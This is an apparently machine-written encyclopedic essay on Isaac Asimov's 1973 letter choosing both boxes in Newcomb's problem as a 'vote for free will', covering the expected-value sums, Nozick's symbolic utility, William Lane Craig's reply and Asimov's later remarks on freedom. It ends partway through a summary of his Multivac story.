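# Isaac Asimov's choice of both boxes in Newcomb's problem as a vote for free will

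## What problem was Asimov answering?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. A highly reliable predictor forecasts whether a player will take one box or two and fills the boxes accordingly, and then the player chooses. In 1973 Isaac Asimov, the science fiction and popular science author, wrote to *Scientific American* that he would take both boxes. He expected to lose a million dollars by doing so, and he called the choice a vote for free will. Fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus on the problem (Neal 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*).

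### The rules

Two closed boxes stand on a table. The first always holds $1,000. The second holds either $1 million or nothing, and the player cannot see which. The player may take only the second box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing), and keeps whatever money is inside. Some time earlier, say a week, a being with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices made a forecast of this one. If this being, the Predictor, expected one-boxing, it put the million in the second box. If it expected two-boxing, it left the second box empty. The player knows all of this, and nothing the player does now can alter the contents of either box. Four results are possible:

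| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An obvious way to try to defeat the Predictor is to toss a coin, since even an excellent judge of character cannot foresee how a coin will land. Robert Nozick, the Harvard philosopher who first wrote about the problem, countered this with a rule that the Predictor leaves the second box empty if it expects the player to randomise. The Predictor then has to foresee only the decision to toss. If it does, a player who lets a fair coin decide gets either $1,000 or nothing, an average of $500.

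Nozick did not specify what the Predictor was. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, his guest installment of Martin Gardner's magazine column in March 1974, he called it "the Being" and suggested that it might be a graduate student from another planet, who measures the state of our brains to test a theory of human psychology, or God. Asimov took up the suggestion of God. The money is the same either way as long as the player trusts the forecasts, though Neal excludes any omniscient being who can see the future directly. Nozick's Predictor is only "almost certainly" right, so the results of $0 and $1,001,000 remain possible, if unlikely.

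### Two arguments that cannot both be right

The Dominance argument starts from the fact that the second box already either contains the million or doesn't. If it does, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If it doesn't, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each case, so the player doesn't need to know whether the million is there.

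The expected-utility argument starts from the Predictor's record, which makes it almost certain that the Predictor has foreseen the player's choice. A player who takes both boxes will therefore almost certainly get $1,000, while a player who takes only one will almost certainly get $1 million. So the player should take only one box and give up the $1,000.

Gardner (1986), in *Knotted Doughnuts and Other Mathematical Entertainments*, recounts how Nozick made each argument harder to dismiss. Suppose that in every earlier game the one-boxers left with a million and the two-boxers with a thousand. An onlooker could sensibly give long odds that the next two-boxer will find the second box empty, and so could the two-boxer himself just before he opens it, which makes his choice seem foolish. But suppose the far side of the second box is transparent and a friend is looking in. Whether the friend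 sees a full box or an empty one, he wants the player to take both.

Many of the magazine's readers rejected the Dominance argument because such reasoning fails when the act changes the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort either way, and that he had therefore better not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying raises his chance of passing. These readers thought the two-boxer makes the same mistake, since the million is far more likely to be there for a player who takes one box.

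Nozick had considered and rejected this reply in his original essay, and he repeated his reason in the 1974 commentary. He imagined a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency toward scholarship. T did not have the gene. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he picks baseball because an academic career would be a sign that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is good evidence about who his father is, but it cannot affect who his father is. If such evidence is no reason to play baseball, it is hard to see why it should be a reason to leave $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem.

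He did not think this settled the matter. He warned that a clear case cannot decide a difficult one merely by resembling it, because whatever makes the difficult case difficult may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who relies on the parallel must explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much less clear than the career choice.

### Two ways to do the sum

An expected value is an average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Both camps can calculate one, but they get different answers because they use different probabilities.

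The evidential calculation uses the probability of each content of the second box *given the choice made*. Take a Predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxing comes out $979,000 ahead, and it would still win with a much less accurate Predictor. For one who is right 90 per cent of the time, Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate an expected $900,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing. If the Predictor is right with probability *p*, one-boxing wins whenever 1,000,000*p* is greater than 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*). *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), a chapter on the column and its readers, sets out this general comparison and gives the threshold as 50.05 per cent, slightly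 better than a coin toss.

The causal calculation treats the content of the second box as unaffected by the choice. It therefore uses one fixed probability, *q*, that the million is there, and uses it for both options:

- One-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever *q* is, which is the Dominance argument restated as a sum. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also write the two-boxer's payoff with a forecast probability that the player cannot affect.

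The 99 per cent figure affects the causal calculation only through *q*, which depends on what the player expects himself to do. Someone who thinks himself equally likely to take one box or two should put *q* at one half, which makes one-boxing worth $500,000 and two-boxing worth $501,000. Someone already certain that he will take both should put *q* at 0.01, which makes them worth $10,000 and $11,000. Asimov resembles this second player, since he wrote that he would two-box without hesitation. Two-boxing is worth $11,000 to him under either calculation. The calculations differ only on the value of one-boxing, the option he gives up, which is worth $990,000 on the evidential calculation and $10,000 on the causal one.

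The terms "causal" and "evidential" decision theory are newer than Asimov's letter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal version in a private letter of 1972. He replaced the probability that the box is full *given* one-boxing with the probability that it *would be* full if the player were to take one box. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print and separated causal from evidential decision theory only in 1978, so readers in 1973 had to argue from dominance and expected utility alone.

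Both calculations include only money. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that the player values an outcome solely by the money obtained. Asimov cared about something besides the money, so strictly speaking he was making a different decision about the same boxes.

### From Newcomb to *Scientific American*

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, thought of the problem in 1960 while puzzling over the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must separately decide whether to betray each other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the two prisoners think alike, each one's choice is a good predictor of the other's, which makes the dilemma very similar to Newcomb's problem.

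Wolpert and Benford note that Newcomb never published his problem. Nozick heard it at a cocktail party in 1963 from Martin David Kruskal, a Princeton scientist and a friend of Newcomb's. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick as calling it "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick discussed the problem in his doctoral dissertation and then in an essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", for a volume in honour of the philosopher Carl Hempel. The volume is dated 1969, though Gardner's columns give 1970.

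Nozick's essay tentatively favoured two-boxing. Gardner summarises it as concluding that one should take only the second box if the Predictor is infallible, and both if there is any chance of error. Nozick was understandably unhappy with this conclusion, because it makes the choice depend on the difference between a Predictor who never errs and one who errs once in twenty billion cases.

Gardner devoted the July 1973 instalment of "Mathematical Games", his monthly column on recreational mathematics, to Newcomb's problem, which he presented as a puzzle about free will. The column opens with the old dilemma that the will does not seem free if earlier events cause our decisions, but our decisions seem haphazard if nothing causes them. It closes by asking whether the paradox might vindicate free will by showing that no such predictor could exist. Scientific American's list of columns begins that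 month's entry with "Free will revisited". Asimov's reply therefore addressed the question Gardner had raised, though it can look like a change of subject to anyone who knows the problem from decision theory.

The two Newcomb columns appeared in Scientific American in July 1973 and March 1974, according to the magazine's list *Articles by Martin Gardner Alluded to in "Let the Games Continue"* (2014). Some accounts get the date wrong. The *Newcomb's problem* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, for example, gives March 1973, but another list from the magazine shows that month's column was about John Napier's calculating rods.

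Twenty years later, Gardner still counted the July column among those that had drawn the most response, according to *The Top Ten Martin Gardner Scientific American Articles*. He asked Nozick to look over the letters, more than 650 pages of them, and left them in a large carton on Nozick's desk after the two had lunch at Harvard. Nozick sent back a commentary, which Gardner received in October 1973 and ran as the column for March 1974. Asimov's letter is therefore known through excerpts that Nozick chose, although they appeared in Gardner's column. Asimov must have written it after the July issue came out and before Nozick finished the commentary in October.

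### What the other readers wrote

Nozick counted the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine favoured taking only the second box and 37 favoured taking both. Five recommended some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that the Predictor cannot exist because assuming its existence leads to a contradiction. The counts are poor evidence of what readers in general thought, because they include only people who cared enough to write in. Nozick had earlier found his own friends and students almost evenly divided. If Asimov's letter was among the 148, it was one of the 37 that favoured taking both boxes.

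Many one-boxers did the evidential calculation, found the threshold of 50.05 per cent and saw no problem left to solve. Many also thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the Predictor. Nozick corrected them, explaining that someone who accepts the Dominance argument expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Several two-boxers complained that rational people would do worse here than irrational ones, but did not change their minds. So Asimov was not unusual in expecting to lose the million.

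The two-boxers made little effort to explain where the one-boxers had gone wrong. An exception was William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University, who objected that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people when they should compare what the same person would get from each choice. Other correspondents criticized the set-up. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, argued that the Predictor would have to know about every light signal on its way to the player's eyes, which would require information that travels faster than light.

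A few respondents refused the choice as offered. Robert Pitkin, the editor of *American Legion Magazine*, imagined Dr. Matrix, a numerologist, walking in with a scanner, checking the boxes and taking only those with money in them, which Pitkin called "a stunning victory for free will". Nozick asked what would prevent the Being from taking the scanner into account. Nathan Whiting of New York would take both boxes but open only the first. Ralph Goodrich of Colorado would take the first box alone, which guarantees $1,000 and gives up any chance of the million. Richard Miles of California proposed charging a bystander $10,000 for the contents of whatever he was about to choose.

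Nozick remarked that such letter writers "struck blows for free will", and he quoted Asimov directly after them. Whiting and Goodrich had tried to do something the Predictor's two forecasts did not cover. But Asimov chose both boxes, a standard option that he was almost sure the Predictor had foreseen. He never mentions the extra $1,000 in the excerpts Nozick printed.

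## What did Asimov argue, and does it justify taking both boxes?

The excerpt in Gardner's column has three ellipses, so Nozick left out an unknown amount of the letter. The excerpt begins with the decision to take both boxes.

Asimov then says he is a determinist, meaning that he thinks earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human choices. But he believes that anyone "worthy of being considered a human being", himself included, would prefer free will "if such a thing could exist". These views are consistent, since a person can wish something were true while thinking it false or even impossible. His argument therefore starts from a claim about what people should want, and he gives no reason to think that anyone has free will.

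Next he supposes that you take both boxes and find the second one empty because God foresaw your choice, which he says will "almost certainly" happen. You will then have shown that you were willing to gamble on God's "nonomniscience" and your own free will, and willingly given up a million dollars to show it. Asimov calls this a snap of the finger at the Almighty and "a vote, however futile, for free will".

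Unlike a gamble, though, a vote can be worth casting even when you know that your side will lose. A gamble is sensible if the chance of winning is good enough for the stake, and Asimov has just said that he will almost certainly lose. If the second box is empty, the player misses out on the million and is left with only the $1,000 in the first box and the vote he cast.

If God instead "has muffed" and left the million in the box, the player gets the money and also proves that God is not omniscient, which Asimov considers "far more important".

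Finally, he says that the one-boxer gets the "damned million" but is a slave, has shown a willingness to be a slave for money, and is nobody Asimov would recognise as human. Being foreseen cannot be what sets the one-boxer apart, because God foresees the two-boxer just as reliably. If determinism makes people slaves, two-boxers are slaves too. The one-boxer's particular fault is his willingness to do what the Predictor pays people to do.

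### Why this is not the Dominance argument

The dominance argument depends entirely on the extra $1,000, but Asimov's reasoning would work just as well if the first box were empty.

The two arguments also differ on what the player loses. According to the Dominance argument, a two-boxer who finds the second box empty has lost nothing, since he would have gone home with no money if he had left the first box behind. Asimov says that this player has given up a million dollars. That makes sense only if you compare him with the people who take one box and find it full, as the evidential calculation does. Asimov needs the loss to be real, because if taking both boxes simply earned the player an extra $1,000, it would show very little about what he was prepared to sacrifice for free will.

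Asimov's letter also leaves out a case. He considers both a full and an empty second box for the player who takes both boxes, but only a full one for the player who takes just the second. If a one-boxer finds the box empty, the Predictor must have wrongly expected him to take both. The player gets no money, but he has proof that the Predictor can be wrong, which Asimov valued above a million dollars.

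Nozick noticed this, remarking in a parenthesis after the excerpt that no one had written in to defend one-boxing on the grounds that it brings either the million or a demonstration that the Being is fallible, and that either would be desirable. This mirror-image argument has an advantage over Asimov's, because the one-boxer is certain to get either the million or the proof, while Asimov's two-boxer gets both or, far more probably, neither.

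### What the vote has to be worth

Neither Asimov nor Nozick put a price on defiance, but the sums are short. They need two quantities besides the money. The Expressive value, *V*, is what two-boxing is worth to the player as an act of defiance, over and above one-boxing, whatever the boxes hold. It covers both the satisfaction of casting the vote and the shame of the slave, which the two-boxer avoids. The Exposure value, *D*, is what it is worth to him to prove the Predictor wrong, by whichever choice he does it. If both are in dollars, the four results look like this:

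| | Second box full | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the second box | $1,000,000 | *D* |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 + *V* + *D* | $1,000 + *V* |

With *p* again as the probability that the Predictor is right, the evidential calculation gives:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*p* + *D*(1 − *p*)
- Two-boxing: 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*) + *V* + *D*(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the first line from the second, two-boxing is ahead by

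*V* + 1,001,000 − 2,000,000*p*

and *D* has cancelled out. The Predictor is as likely to be wrong about a one-boxer as about a two-boxer, so a wish to catch it out is no reason to prefer either choice. Nozick's aside was therefore correct, and the part of the letter that Asimov called far more important does nothing for his conclusion.

If *V* is zero, the result is the money-only threshold of 50.05 per cent. If the Predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, *V* has to be more than $799,000 to justify taking both boxes. At 99 per cent it has to be more than $979,000. If the Predictor never errs, it has to be more than $999,000, which is the million less the $1,000 that the two-boxer takes home.

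These figures treat every dollar as equally valuable. William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, suggested in his letter that people who choose differently merely have different utility curves for money. Nozick doubted this, since people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may agree about ordinary gambles. But the curve does affect how much someone gives up by taking both boxes as a vote for free will. The $979,000 figure overstates the loss for someone who has little use for a second half-million.

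Asimov might also object to giving *D* to the one-boxer. Perhaps he would see nothing glorious in a proof that someone stumbled on while acting like a slave. An empty box would be just as good evidence against God's omniscience, but people can value the same evidence differently depending on how they came by it. Even so, the objection helps his case only a little. If only the two-boxer can enjoy the proof, and the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the two-boxer has a one in a hundred chance of enjoying it. A proof worth $10 million to him then adds $100,000 to the value of two-boxing, and *V* must still be more than $879,000.

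### When exposing the Predictor backfires

With *q* again as the fixed probability that the second box is full, the causal calculation gives:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*q* + *D*(1 − *q*)
- Two-boxing: 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 + *V* + *Dq*

Two-boxing is now ahead by

*V* + 1,000 + *D*(2*q* − 1)

If *D* is zero, the extra $1,000 is enough to make two-boxing the better choice, so the player doesn't need *V* or Asimov's argument. But this time *D* does not cancel, and it counts against taking both boxes when *q* is below one half.

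If a player is sure that the second box is empty, *q* is zero. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 + *V* to him, and taking one is worth *D*. If *D* is larger, he should take only the empty box, giving up $1,000 to show that the Predictor was wrong. The Dominance argument then fails for him, because it requires two-boxing to be better whatever the second box contains.

Asimov is very close to being this player. He thinks the second box will almost certainly be empty, and he values the proof at more than a million dollars. With *q* at 0.01 and *D* at exactly $1 million, *V* has to be more than $979,000 before he should take both boxes, the same figure as in the evidential calculation. His *D* is above $1 million, so his *V* has to be higher too, and his enthusiasm for exposing God's mistakes therefore makes two-boxing harder to justify.

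One-boxing to embarrass the Predictor is an unstable plan, however. Once the player settles on it, a Predictor with such a good record has probably foreseen it and put the million in the second box. Taking one box would then not embarrass the Predictor, while taking both would bring the player the million, the $1,000 and the proof. So he should switch to both boxes. But the Predictor has probably foreseen the switch as well and left the second box empty, so the player again has a reason to take only one.

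Suppose *V* is $100,000 and *D* is $500,000. One-boxing is then better if *q* is below 0.399, and two-boxing is better if *q* is above it. Each time he decides, his decision is evidence that moves *q* to the side of 0.399 where the other choice is better. Tossing a coin won't help, because of Nozick's rule about players who randomise.

Some of the magazine's readers had a related scheme, which was to try to decide on one box while the Predictor could still notice, and hope to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick commented that they gave the Predictor "too little credit", and so does a player who hopes to surprise it by taking one box.

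The player can escape the circle if *V* + 1,000 is greater than *D*. Two-boxing is then better even when he is certain that the second box is empty, so he has no reason to reconsider. The wish to prove God wrong therefore cannot support Asimov's choice under the evidential calculation, and under the causal one it counts against two-boxing for as long as he expects an empty box. If anything in the letter supports his choice, it is the value of the vote itself.

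### Can a gesture be worth a million dollars?

Seventeen years after the column, Nozick proposed in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) that decision theory should make room for this kind of value, which he called symbolic utility. He returns to Newcomb's problem in the work's two lectures, which became the first two chapters of *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), but doesn't mention Asimov.

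Decision theorists normally value an act for what it is likely to bring about or, if they are evidentialists, for what it indicates. Nozick added that an act can symbolise something, and that some of the value of what it symbolises can pass back to the act. He began with Freud's account of neurotic behaviour, in which a compulsive hand-washer is trying to wash away guilt. He thought much the same happens in sane and admirable lives, where a person may behave ethically partly because doing so symbolises being a rational creature who makes laws for himself.

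He also considered a slightly different version, in which the symbol lets the person express an attitude and the person values expressing it. This is closer to Asimov's own wording, since Asimov says the two-boxer will have "expressed" a willingness to gamble.

According to Nozick, one sign that a person values an act symbolically is that he persists in it despite strong evidence that it doesn't bring about the intended result. Asimov fits this description, since he himself calls his vote futile. Nozick also thought that symbols allow us to achieve, in a sense, things that are "causally or conceptually impossible". The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out to him that it is unclear how to assign a utility to an impossible situation. Nozick conceded the difficulty but would not rule out that even an incoherent situation might have high utility for us. Asimov needs that possibility, because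 he isn't sure that free will could exist.

Nozick put symbolic utility into a formula for what he called the decision-value of an act:

*DV* = *W*c × *CEU* + *W*e × *EEU* + *W*s × *SU*

*CEU* and *EEU* are the act's expected utilities on the causal and evidential calculations, *SU* is its symbolic utility, and the three *W*s are the weights the player gives these utilities. Nozick included both calculations because he noticed that hardly anyone follows either one consistently. If the first box holds $1 instead of $1,000, people who favoured two-boxing no longer want to risk the million for it. If it holds $900,000, one-boxers no longer want to leave it, although with a 99 per cent accurate Predictor the evidential calculation favours leaving anything under $980,000. He concluded that both calculations capture legitimate reasons. He did not say how large the weights should be, and Slate calls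 the resulting view "unhelpful".

It is some help with Asimov, though. If we leave *D* aside and assume that the weights on the two calculations add up to one, then with a Predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the causal calculation favours two-boxing by $1,000 and the evidential calculation favours one-boxing by $979,000. Without symbolic utility, the player should take both boxes only if he gives the evidential calculation less than 1/980 of the weight. If he weights the two calculations equally, he should take both boxes only if the symbolic term adds more than $489,000. So unless a player is almost completely confident in the causal calculation, he needs something like Asimov's vote to justify taking both boxes.

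Nozick would have objected to treating *V* as a fixed amount added to everything in the two-boxing row, as the earlier sums do. He argued that what an act symbolises depends on the whole situation, including the alternatives and their payoffs. In Asimov's case, if the second box could hold at most $5, taking both would be a weak insult to God. If the Predictor rewarded two-boxing and punished one-boxing, the defiant player would take one box. A value of *V* that is right for the standard payoffs may therefore be wrong for others.

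Whether taking both boxes is a vote for free will also depends on the player's reasons, and some players make Asimov's choice without intending such a vote. Nozick noted that some two-boxers console themselves for their small winnings with the thought that the Predictor rewards irrationality, and he suspected that they attach great utility, perhaps symbolic utility, to being rational.

It is harder to say whether a value like this is a good reason to act. An economist might reply that only real results count, and that a million dollars is a real result. Nozick asked why causing something should be so much better than symbolising it that the symbol counts for nothing. People who care about honour, love or moral principle don't ignore what their actions symbolise, and he doubted that anyone who did would have much left to want. He therefore treated symbolic utility as a legitimate part of rational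 choice, where others might have treated it as a psychological explanation of why people choose irrationally.

But Nozick also saw the danger of acts that mean so much to people that they do them despite terrible consequences. His examples were compulsive hand-washing and drug prohibition. He said a rational person would look for a less harmful symbol that was almost as satisfying. Losing a million dollars isn't as terrible, but the advice still applies. Asimov could take one box, collect the money and spend some of it on publishing attacks on divine omniscience. He would presumably answer that the sacrifice is what gives his vote its meaning. That is a fair answer, and Asimov also meets Nozick's request that people stay aware of when a connection is only symbolic.

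Asimov's weakest step is from wanting free will to valuing the vote so highly. Nozick assumed that a symbolic act is worth at most as much as the thing it stands for, and he left open how much of that value the act takes on. So even if every decent human being would prefer to have free will, as Asimov says, they need not all place the same value on a gesture toward it. If Asimov really did value the gesture at more than a million dollars, he had a reason to take both boxes. He had no comparable reason to call the one-boxer a slave, since a one-boxer may long for free will just as much and still decline to pay $979,000 for a vote that cannot bring it about.

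## How has the letter been read?

Few people have discussed Asimov's letter in print, and most of them give it a paragraph or less. William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher of religion, gives the fullest response. He quotes most of the excerpt, then argues with other philosophers for the rest of his paper.

### Did Asimov reject divine omniscience?

Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, defends divine foreknowledge, God's knowledge of choices before people make them. He also believes in human freedom, so he has to answer theological fatalists, who hold that if God already knows what you will do, you cannot do anything else. Newcomb's problem seems to support them. The philosopher Don Locke, for example, argued that once an infallible Predictor has made one forecast, it can no longer make the other, and that the player likewise cannot make the other choice.

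Some people accept free will and reject foreknowledge. Craig's main example is the philosopher George Schlesinger, who argued that an infallible, omniscient Predictor cannot exist. Craig then writes that "an exultant Isaac Asimov" proclaims something similar, and later refers to both men as rejecting divine omniscience.

The letter doesn't support this reading. In the passage Craig quotes, Asimov says that he is a determinist, that God will almost certainly have foreseen his choice, and that his vote is futile. He would be delighted to catch God in a mistake, but he doesn't argue that God makes any, whereas Schlesinger claimed to have proved that no perfect Predictor is possible. Craig is right that "almost certainly" leaves a small chance of error and that an infallible God leaves none. But Nozick's version of the problem leaves the same small chance, so Asimov may only have been following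 its terms.

Craig's quotation also stops just before Asimov calls the one-boxer a slave. Someone who knew the letter only from Craig's paper could easily think that Asimov's case depended on God making a wrong prediction. The omission also lets Craig argue that one-boxing is the only rational choice without addressing Asimov's reason for despising it.

### Craig's argument for taking one box

Nozick's Predictor might work by measuring brains, but Craig thinks God is different because God knows the future choice itself. In his original essay, Nozick had accepted that if the Predictor in some sense sees what you are going to do, "there is no problem" and you should take only the second box.

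Craig's argument, which he credits to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, has three steps:

1. If you were to take both boxes, God would have believed that you would take both.
2. If you were to take both boxes and God had believed that you would, God would have left the second box empty.
3. So if you were to take both boxes, the second box would be empty.

The same reasoning shows that if you were to take only the second box, the million would be in it.

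Step 1 is the controversial one, because it makes a past belief depend on a present choice. J. L. Mackie and others objected that this requires causes to work backward in time. Craig replies that the dependence isn't causal. If you take one box on Friday, it was already true on Monday that you would. Your choice makes the Monday statement true without sending anything back to Monday, and God knows it because God knows every true statement. This may work for a being that knows truths without finding them out, but it wouldn't help the graduate student from another planet, who needs evidence before he can fill the boxes.

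According to Nozick's commentary in Gardner's column, Newcomb saw a further difficulty for anyone who thinks the choice affects the forecast. Suppose the Predictor leaves a slip of paper with a number on it in the second box, and the player gets the million only if the number is prime. The player's choice would then seem to determine whether a number is prime. Nozick answered that the choice would affect which number the Predictor wrote down, not whether that number is prime. He was speaking for believers in backward causation, but Craig could say the same about God's beliefs.

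Philosophers also disagree about what to hold fixed when we imagine a different choice. David Lewis held the past fixed. If the second box is empty, it would still have been empty had the player taken only that one, and he would have been $1,000 poorer. Terence Horgan held the Predictor's accuracy fixed and let the past vary, so by taking only the second box, the player would have found a million. Horgan eventually called the debate a "hopeless stalemate". Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, but Craig doesn't need to win the debate if the predictor is an infallible God. There is then no possible situation in which the player takes both boxes and God expected him to take only one, so the past cannot stay the same while the choice changes.

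Craig also redraws the payoff table, with help from the political scientist Steven Brams. In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), Brams uses game theory to ask how an omniscient or omnipotent being would act differently from us. The columns in the new table are "Predictor right" and "Predictor wrong" instead of the two forecasts. Neither choice is better in both columns, so the Dominance argument doesn't apply, and a player who trusts the Predictor takes one box. I doubt this would persuade many two-boxers, since they can reply that new column headings don't change what is in the box.

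Asimov agrees with Craig that one-boxing pays better, but refuses to do it. Like Craig and unlike Lewis, he counts the million as a real loss to the two-boxer. Craig's tables list only monetary payoffs, so they cannot show that Asimov was wrong to refuse.

### Is the one-boxer still free?

Craig's defence of freedom comes closer to answering the letter. Suppose the million is in the second box because you are going to take only that box. Then you will not take both, but Craig denies that this means you *could* not. If you had been going to take both, God would have believed that instead. Craig quotes the philosopher James Cargile's remark that the player is free and "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice".

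If Craig is right, being foreseen doesn't by itself make anyone a slave, but his argument doesn't answer Asimov's complaint about the one-boxer's willingness. It also doesn't give Asimov the free will he wanted, because Asimov doubted free will as a determinist, and Craig argues only that foreknowledge doesn't threaten free will.

Dennis Ahern, another philosopher Craig discusses, found the question much harder. He thought we must accept either that we have some control over what God believed in the past, without backward causation, or that an otherwise free action stops being free simply because someone foreknew it. He found both implausible, so he left the paradox unresolved.

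Craig answers that if Ahern's reasoning is correct, foreknowledge leads to a contradiction and Ahern should reject it. That would follow if Ahern had refuted both options. But if he had only shown that both are hard to believe, he could reasonably say that one must be true and that he didn't know which. Craig himself accepts the first option, since he concludes that our decisions determine God's past beliefs about them.

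Ahern also describes why one-boxing is uncomfortable even if it is the right strategy. The player who takes only the second box knows that there is $1,001,000 on the table, but he must also believe that he wouldn't have got it if he had taken both boxes. Craig admits that "a feeling of strangeness remains" but says that the feeling is no argument for fatalism.

Schlesinger did try to turn the choice of both boxes into an argument, using Nozick's friend, who can see into the second box from its far side. If a friend who always advises what is best for you says to take both, and taking only one is still right, then it is not in your best interests to do what is in your best interests, which is a contradiction. Schlesinger added that the Predictor, having sealed the boxes, would have to admit that the player could lose nothing by trying to take both.

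Craig replies that the friend doesn't know enough. A friend who understood the Predictor would see the million and be glad that you were about to take one box, or see an empty box and be sorry that you were about to take both. Craig then considers a player who can see the money himself, and says that if this player took both boxes, the million he had seen would turn out to be "hallucinatory or in some way unreal".

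This is a lot to accept to save the argument. If a player could see a million dollars and then took both boxes, most people would conclude that the Predictor had made a mistake. Craig cannot say so, because his God doesn't make mistakes. But Asimov's God might have "muffed", and if the Predictor can make mistakes, the advice of Schlesinger's friend is still hard to dismiss.

### A proof, a snub or a pointless fight

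The chapter *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* calls the letter particularly delightful and retells it in French. Asimov said that a full second box would prove that God is not omniscient. In the retelling, a full box would also prove once and for all that free will exists. Asimov didn't claim this, and it doesn't follow, because a Predictor can be wrong about a choice that earlier events fully determined. The retelling also omits "almost certainly" and "however futile", which makes Asimov sound much more hopeful than he was.

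The chapter also includes Gardner's own view, from his addendum to the 1986 reprint of the column in *Knotted Doughnuts*. He compared the Predictor to a barber who shaves all the men in his village who don't shave themselves, and only those men. No such barber can exist, since he could neither shave himself nor leave himself unshaven. Gardner thought the conflict between the two arguments likewise shows that no being can make predictions that causally interact with the events it predicts, which would mean there is no Predictor for Asimov to defy.

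Jim Holt was less approving in a 2002 article for Slate, where he wrote that Asimov "perversely plumped for the two-box choice" to assert his free will and snub God. Holt doesn't explain why the choice was perverse, but he says what he would do himself. He would take both boxes against a human predictor who relied on statistics about how different kinds of people choose. Against a genie, a god or a genuine clairvoyant, he would probably take one, in case his choice could somehow affect the forecast. Since Asimov was playing against God, Holt would probably have advised him to take one.

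Holt points out that a statistical predictor wouldn't need any special gift. Most of the magazine's readers favoured one-boxing, so anyone who always predicted it for them would be right about 70 per cent of the time. Asimov would have beaten this predictor and won $1,001,000. But he would have proved nothing he cared about, because nobody thinks a person with a table of averages is omniscient, and his gesture would only work against a predictor who was almost sure to be right.

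Newcomb made the opposite choice. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer who published several papers with him, recalls in his article with David Wolpert that Newcomb said he would just take the second box. Wolpert and Benford give his reason as "Why fight a God-like being?" Benford's recollection appeared in print many years after the problem did, but Holt also describes Newcomb as a one-boxer.

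Newcomb and Asimov seem to have agreed about nearly everything except which choice to make. Both thought of the Predictor as something like God, and both expected anyone who defied it by taking both boxes to lose. Newcomb took this as a reason not to defy it, while Asimov thought that anyone who submitted for money gave up something worth more than the money.

### What else Asimov said about freedom

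Asimov returned to the subject of free will in October 1976, three years after the letter, in a discussion at a college in Brockport, New York, published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987). He described psychohistory, the fictional science in his *Foundation* stories, as "the struggle between free will and determinism". He had taken the idea from the physics of gases. Nobody can predict where a single molecule will go, but the gas laws predict very accurately what the whole gas will do. He thought a science might similarly predict societies in a galaxy with quintillions of people, without being able to predict any one person.

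Newcomb's Predictor can predict what an individual will do, which psychohistory can't. A citizen of Asimov's galactic empire could surprise the psychohistorians every day without making their forecasts wrong. In answer to a question added for publication, Asimov said he had taken care that his heroes won when psychohistory was on their side and lost when it wasn't, which is roughly how he expected his own game against God to go.

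Asimov also said in 1976 that when machines become intelligent enough to replace us, they should. He didn't believe that *Homo sapiens* had "any divine right to the top rung", and he thought we were looking after the Earth so badly that the sooner something replaced us, the better for other forms of life. This is an odd view for someone willing to give up a million dollars to defy God, but it doesn't contradict that choice. A person can think that a better species should succeed ours and still refuse to do what a superior being wants in return for money.

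In another exchange, closer to the letter, an interviewer reminded Asimov of a debate from about 1938 over whether the Earth should surrender to a superior civilisation that invaded it. Asimov had said that it should fight. He explained that in the year of Munich he couldn't help thinking of surrender to the Nazis, and that as a Jew he would have been better off dead. By 1976 nuclear war could destroy everyone, and he no longer accepted that humanity should die rather than submit, though he didn't object to an individual choosing death over surrender for himself. Asimov's choice of both boxes is consistent with this view, since he gives up only his own million.

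Asimov published a story about a much larger sacrifice on 5 January 1975, ten months after his letter appeared in Gardner's column. *The Life and Times of Multivac* (Asimov, 1975) is set after catastrophes have left only five million people alive. Multivac, a worldwide computer with millions of robots, keeps them comfortable and safe. It lets them say whatever they like, because talk is unimportant, but it prevents or punishes acts against it. Some of the survivors call this slavery.

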